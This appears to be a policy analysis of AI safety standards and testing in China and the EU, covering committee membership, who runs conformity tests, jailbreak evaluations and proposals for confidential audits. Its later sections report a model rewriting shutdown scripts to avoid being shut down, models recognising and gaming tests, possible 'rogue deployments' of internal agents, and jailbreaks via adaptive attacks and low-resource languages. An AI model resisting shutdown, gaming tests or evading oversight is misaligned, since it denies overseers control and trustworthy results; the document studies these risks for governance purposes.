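Researchers broadly agree that this work is unfinished. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists loss-of-control risk assessment and secure infrastructure for evaluations as topics for research. In January CAICT said that AI safety testing was getting harder and that defences were still exploratory. More familiar tests are patchy too. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Chinese regulator's technical centre, who said that routine professional testing for poisoned training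 data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails urgently needed to catch up.

Unfinished tests can still show a developer or a regulator where to look, though they can't be used to certify that a model is safe. For example, Concordia AI runs a platform that tracks frontier risks across many models. In May it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control stagnated, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

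### Why the committees left these risks out

Immature testing, the explanation committees and companies would probably give first, accounts well for the lack of pass marks but not for the lack of test requirements. The code, written in 2025 when the science was the same, still commits signatories to testing. TC260 itself requires regular searches for backdoors, although a search that finds nothing proves very little. A committee that requires those searches could also require tests for deception.

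The committees' assignments help explain which risks their standards cover. The Chinese standard supports a filing system meant to keep illegal content from the public, and its 31 risks follow the rules that created that system. JTC 21 works from a request about products with a defined use. The developer of a hiring system, for example, can list the people it might harm. A general-purpose model's worst harms may come from a use nobody planned or from the model's own behaviour. Many of its dangers also arise before there is any product. A model that automates research inside a laboratory may never reach a customer, so neither a Chinese filing nor a European product standard would apply to it.

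The assignments also explain why the same organisation can take these risks seriously in one document and ignore them in another. In September 2024, TC260 described the risk of AI seizing control from humans. Seven months later, it published a standard that did not mention this risk. Its experts evidently knew about it, but they were writing the standard for officials who had to approve chatbots.

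Publishing test questions about biological and chemical weapons could teach attackers what to ask, and developers could train their models on the questions. A standard can still require a test without printing its questions. An approved laboratory could keep them private, as the company behind the DualChem benchmark already does with its chemistry questions. Secrecy is a weak excuse for leaving out tests of self-replication or shutdown evasion, because publishing the outline of such a test gives an attacker very little. The outline could help a model recognise the test, so the details would have to change often.

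Consensus rules probably matter most at SC 42, where China, Russia and the United States all take part. NIST has no members to outvote it, so these rules can't explain its choices. INCITS also works by consensus, yet it has started a project on frontier risk. The rules may still affect what that project produces, because companies that disagree about how dangerous their models are can agree more easily on keeping a risk register than on what a model must not be able to do.

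Some experts have also thought these risks less urgent. In 2025 a large Chinese state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control of human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Less than a year later, Framework 3.0 described models that had already disabled their shutdown scripts and broken into real systems. TC260 chose WG9's priorities five months before Framework 3.0 came out, so its next list will be a better guide to whether the committee intends to test for any of these risks.

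## Who writes the tests, who runs them and what a pass shows

Companies may have another reason to keep difficult tests out of the standards they help write, since they later have to meet those standards. For example, DeepSeek helped draft GB/T 45654, China's main standard for generative AI, which covers DeepSeek's own chatbot.

### Who sits on the committees

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued GB/T 45654, and its preface lists 41 drafting organisations. Twenty-three are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. The others are eight universities, six state bodies and four research institutes. One of the state bodies is a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, whose cybersecurity bureau later inspected services that had completed filing. The list includes no consumer groups or trade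 unions.

Companies are a majority on the list, but they didn't necessarily control the text. Two state organisations come first, where Chinese standards usually put the lead drafters. But the final text dropped several duties from the 2024 document, such as the rule that companies building on somebody else's model must use a filed one. Companies benefited from this, though the list doesn't show whether they asked for it.

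Figures on the makeup of Europe's committee, JTC 21, conflict. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. According to the European Commission, a questionnaire sent out by the committee's own inclusiveness group in March 2025 showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

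The two figures could differ even if both were reported honestly. A questionnaire counts only the people who answer it, and a self-employed consultant who works for technology companies could be counted as a consultancy in one figure and an independent in the other. The Commission couldn't resolve the difference because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

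Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and release minutes and working documents. The Commission replied that turning law into technical specifications requires "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In November 2026 the Ombudsman made a non-binding request that the Commission be more transparent.

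The Commission is right that companies hold much of the technical knowledge, and a committee without their engineers might write tests that nobody could run. That justifies letting company experts take part, but not keeping their employers secret. In their code of conduct, CEN and CENELEC tell participants not to reveal each other's affiliation without consent. GB/T 45654 names all 41 organisations and more than 80 individual drafters, so China tells the public more about who wrote its standard than Europe does.

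The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work, and all four follow JTC 21. The small-business group leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer group has experts in every working group. Its EU grant averages €1.37 million a year and covers all its standards work, not only AI. The environmental group mostly monitors the committee's work.

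The Commission also checks each finished standard before citing it, using a checklist that covers whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether the tests are reproducible. About a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. A strict reviewer could object to prEN 18228, the risk management draft, because it lets each developer choose how much risk is acceptable. But the Commission says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content once the text meets its legal aims.

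### Who runs the tests

In China, the provider runs the first round of tests itself, with its own question bank and rules for judging answers. It also compiles a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which the standard's appendix suggests updating every week. Much of the appendix's assessment method consists of checking the provider's records. To assess data sources, for example, the tester picks at least a tenth of the provider's sampling records and checks that the provider rejected every source above the 5 per cent limit.

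Provincial officials then run their own tests before the service can get a filing number. They also see the provider's questions, so they can notice if those are too easy. They have little time to check, since roughly 120 services completed filing in September and October 2026, about three every working day, and officials also had to handle the applications they refused.

In the EU, Article 43 of the AI Act determines who checks a high-risk system before it goes on the market.

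| System | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, exams, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and the Act's other listed uses, except biometrics | The provider, through "internal control" |
| Biometrics, if the provider has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometrics | A notified body |
| AI in medical devices and other products with their own EU safety laws | Whoever the product law requires, which for most medical devices is a notified body |

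A notified body is an organisation that a member state has approved to carry out such checks. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public authority does the checks instead. Under internal control, the provider confirms that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its own technical documentation, and checks that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, and no outsider has to examine the system unless an authority asks.

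If the provider's tests don't satisfy a notified body, it must run its own, and as a last resort it can demand access to the trained model. A face recognition company that skips the harmonised standards therefore faces an outside examiner who can repeat its tests, while a company selling software that rejects job applicants does not. This is probably because Europe has few organisations that could examine every hiring and credit system. The difference is hard to justify by the likely harm, since missing out on a job can hurt someone as much as a mistaken identity check.

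Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, is voluntary and has a longer chain of checks. A national accreditation body checks the certification body, which then audits the company. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers, a certification body can't advise clients on the management systems it certifies. If it has carried out a company's internal audits, it must wait at least two years before certifying that company. Accreditation is also optional in most countries, so a customer should check that the certificate carries an accreditation mark.

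These rules stop auditors from assessing their own work, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. Notified bodies and Russia's medical laboratories have the same problem. A regulator doesn't depend on the developer's fees, though it usually has less time with the product and knows less about it.

### When the test is too easy

Comparing services' scores at filing with later complaints and inspection results would be the most direct way to find out whether passing China's test predicts safe behaviour. Chinese officials have much of this information, but the public list of filings doesn't include scores. The best available evidence comes from outsiders who test models from the same companies in other ways.

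Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyber attacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned it but agreed the fee in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. The testers compared the model with its April predecessor, two other Chinese models (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. They concluded that the new model was substantially safer than its predecessor and that its dangerous abilities were below those of the leading models in all five areas. The new model could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

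The testers then used adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker changes approach after each refusal. Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. GB/T 45654 doesn't require jailbreak testing, so its refusal test covers only direct requests. Most users ask directly, but probably few of those who want to build a weapon do.

In this case the test measures the right property under conditions that are too mild, so it should be made harder. Several organisations already run harder tests. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, much as China's two refusal banks do, but also tests whether models still refuse under common attacks. Gray Swan, a company, tries to jailbreak models into helping with chemical and biological weapons and has published results for 54 models. Its *Frontier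 Hazard Tracker* reports that a single attempt at a chemical request succeeds 5.7 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 20 tries would have about a 69 per cent chance of succeeding against the first and a 25 per cent chance against the second.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested how much it would cost to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak. A committee could turn this measure into a pass mark, such as "an attack shall cost at least $10,000", but would have to update it as attackers' tools got cheaper. FAR.AI also proposes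 a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use. That standard would be feasible, but it would do little to push the best developers further.

Language can have as large an effect as a jailbreak. Yong, Menghini and Bach found in 2023 that GPT-4 gave useful answers to less than 1 per cent of a set of harmful requests in English. The figure rose to 79 per cent when they translated the requests into little-used languages such as Zulu and counted a request as answered if it succeeded in any of them. GPT-4 is an old model, and developers have since worked on this weakness. The Chinese standard only requires question banks to cover the languages that a service supports, but a user can type in any language.

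### When the test measures something else

The most worrying result in Concordia AI's assessment was that DeepSeek's model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down. It did so in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without guardrails (extra safeguards around the model) and in 12 per cent with them. A model could answer all 2,000 questions in a Chinese question bank correctly and still do this, because the bank doesn't test what a model does with a computer. Making the questions harder would not reveal the behaviour.

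The 40 per cent figure is uncertain because the model often recognised the shutdown benchmark as a test. It might have behaved better than usual, in which case the real rate is higher. It might also have treated the shutdown as part of a puzzle, and would not interfere with a real one. Concordia AI therefore advises caution in interpreting the results. The testers also found that the model had some tendency to search directly for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that models are increasingly recognising tests and gaming them, and warns that developers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

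The difference between 40 and 12 per cent also raises the question of whether to test the model alone or the finished service. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone can run them without the guardrails. China's 90 per cent pass mark applies to the model's unfiltered output, which is the right choice for such models. A test of the finished service would be more useful to someone who only uses DeepSeek's own app. The distinction affects much of the market, because many leading Chinese models have open weights. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst in a tracker of how models behave as agents.

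Concordia AI's monitoring platform follows these risks over time. Its "Risk Index" combines a model's dangerous abilities with how safely it behaves, so the index can rise even while safeguards improve. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* gives the first results, which are from the third quarter of 2025 and cover 15 developers. Over the previous year, the highest index had risen by 31 per cent for cyber attacks, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. The index stayed low throughout for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. For DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, it peaked early and then fell in some areas.

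The severalfold rise that Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in August 2026 also took several models across a key threshold. But version 2.0 of the platform had come out only three weeks earlier, so new tests or new scoring may explain part of the rise.

China's 90 per cent pass mark stayed the same throughout. Even if only part of the August rise is real, the public can learn little about these risks from a filing number, because GB/T 45654 doesn't specifically test for any of them. Researchers in China can measure them. The Shanghai AI Lab, whose director chairs TC260's working group on AI, covers cyber attacks, manipulation, deception, self-replication and automated AI research in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). In an earlier edition, the lab set "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risk, and found that no recent model had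 crossed a red line. TC260 could start from existing thresholds to write pass marks for these risks, though it would first have to decide whether the underlying tests are good enough.

Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which draws on conversations with people in the industry in Shanghai. A company with that attitude will do only the required tests. DeepSeek made an exception when it commissioned Concordia AI's assessment, which no Chinese rule required.

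### Audits with access to confidential information

Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's model from the outside, by sending it requests and reading the answers. The Future of Life Institute has even less evidence to work with. Its seven reviewers grade AI companies on 37 indicators, relying largely on public documents and a survey that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

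Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors see confidential information, as financial auditors do. Depending on the audit, they could examine a model's internals and training, the company's use of computing power and its safety decisions, and interview staff. The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", or AALs:

| Level | What it involves | When |
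|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Now, for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the whole company | Soon, for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

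An AAL-2 audit would differ from an ISO/IEC 42001 audit in two ways. The auditors could choose their own measures and criteria, so a company couldn't pass by setting itself an easy target. They would also look at models that a company uses only internally, which neither China's filing system nor Europe's product standards cover.

In an assessment described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. Tests of a public chatbot could not have supported that conclusion. But the four companies agreed to take part, and companies with more to hide may refuse.

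Deeper audits also take more of the developer's time, because its engineers have to prepare evidence and answer questions. Every outsider with access to a model's weights could leak or steal them, so Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises. Qualified auditors are scarce, and quickly increasing their number could lower the quality. A new model version can also make an audit misleading within days or weeks. The proposal therefore combines occasional deep audits with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

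The cost of an audit is easiest to justify for the few companies with the most capable models, because they can afford it and their mistakes could do the most damage. The same audit would be excessive for a small company that sells software for marking exams, where a modest outside test of the product would be cheaper and probably more informative.

Payment is a bigger obstacle, because an auditor who depends on one large client has a reason to go easy on it, even under strict rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and a body to audit the auditors. They also want other ways of paying auditors. Developers could pay into a common fund and let a public body assign the auditors, which would remove the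 client's choice but require a government willing to run the scheme.

California could be an early test of outside auditing, because SB 53 already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and an auditor could check whether developers follow them. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the state's decisions about the law will also affect AI governance elsewhere.

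Graylin and colleagues report that several people at the Shanghai conference favoured an international standard for safety evaluation, perhaps linked to the UN and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Another proposal was for countries to share tests and recognise each other's results. Some of the Chinese participants also argued that American chip controls leave labs with less computing power for safety tests. That may be true, but the labs also want the chips for other reasons, and nothing guarantees that they would use more of them for testing. Mutual recognition would be most realistic for chemical and biological misuse, where Beijing and Washington both want a model to refuse, and hopeless for questions about Taiwan.
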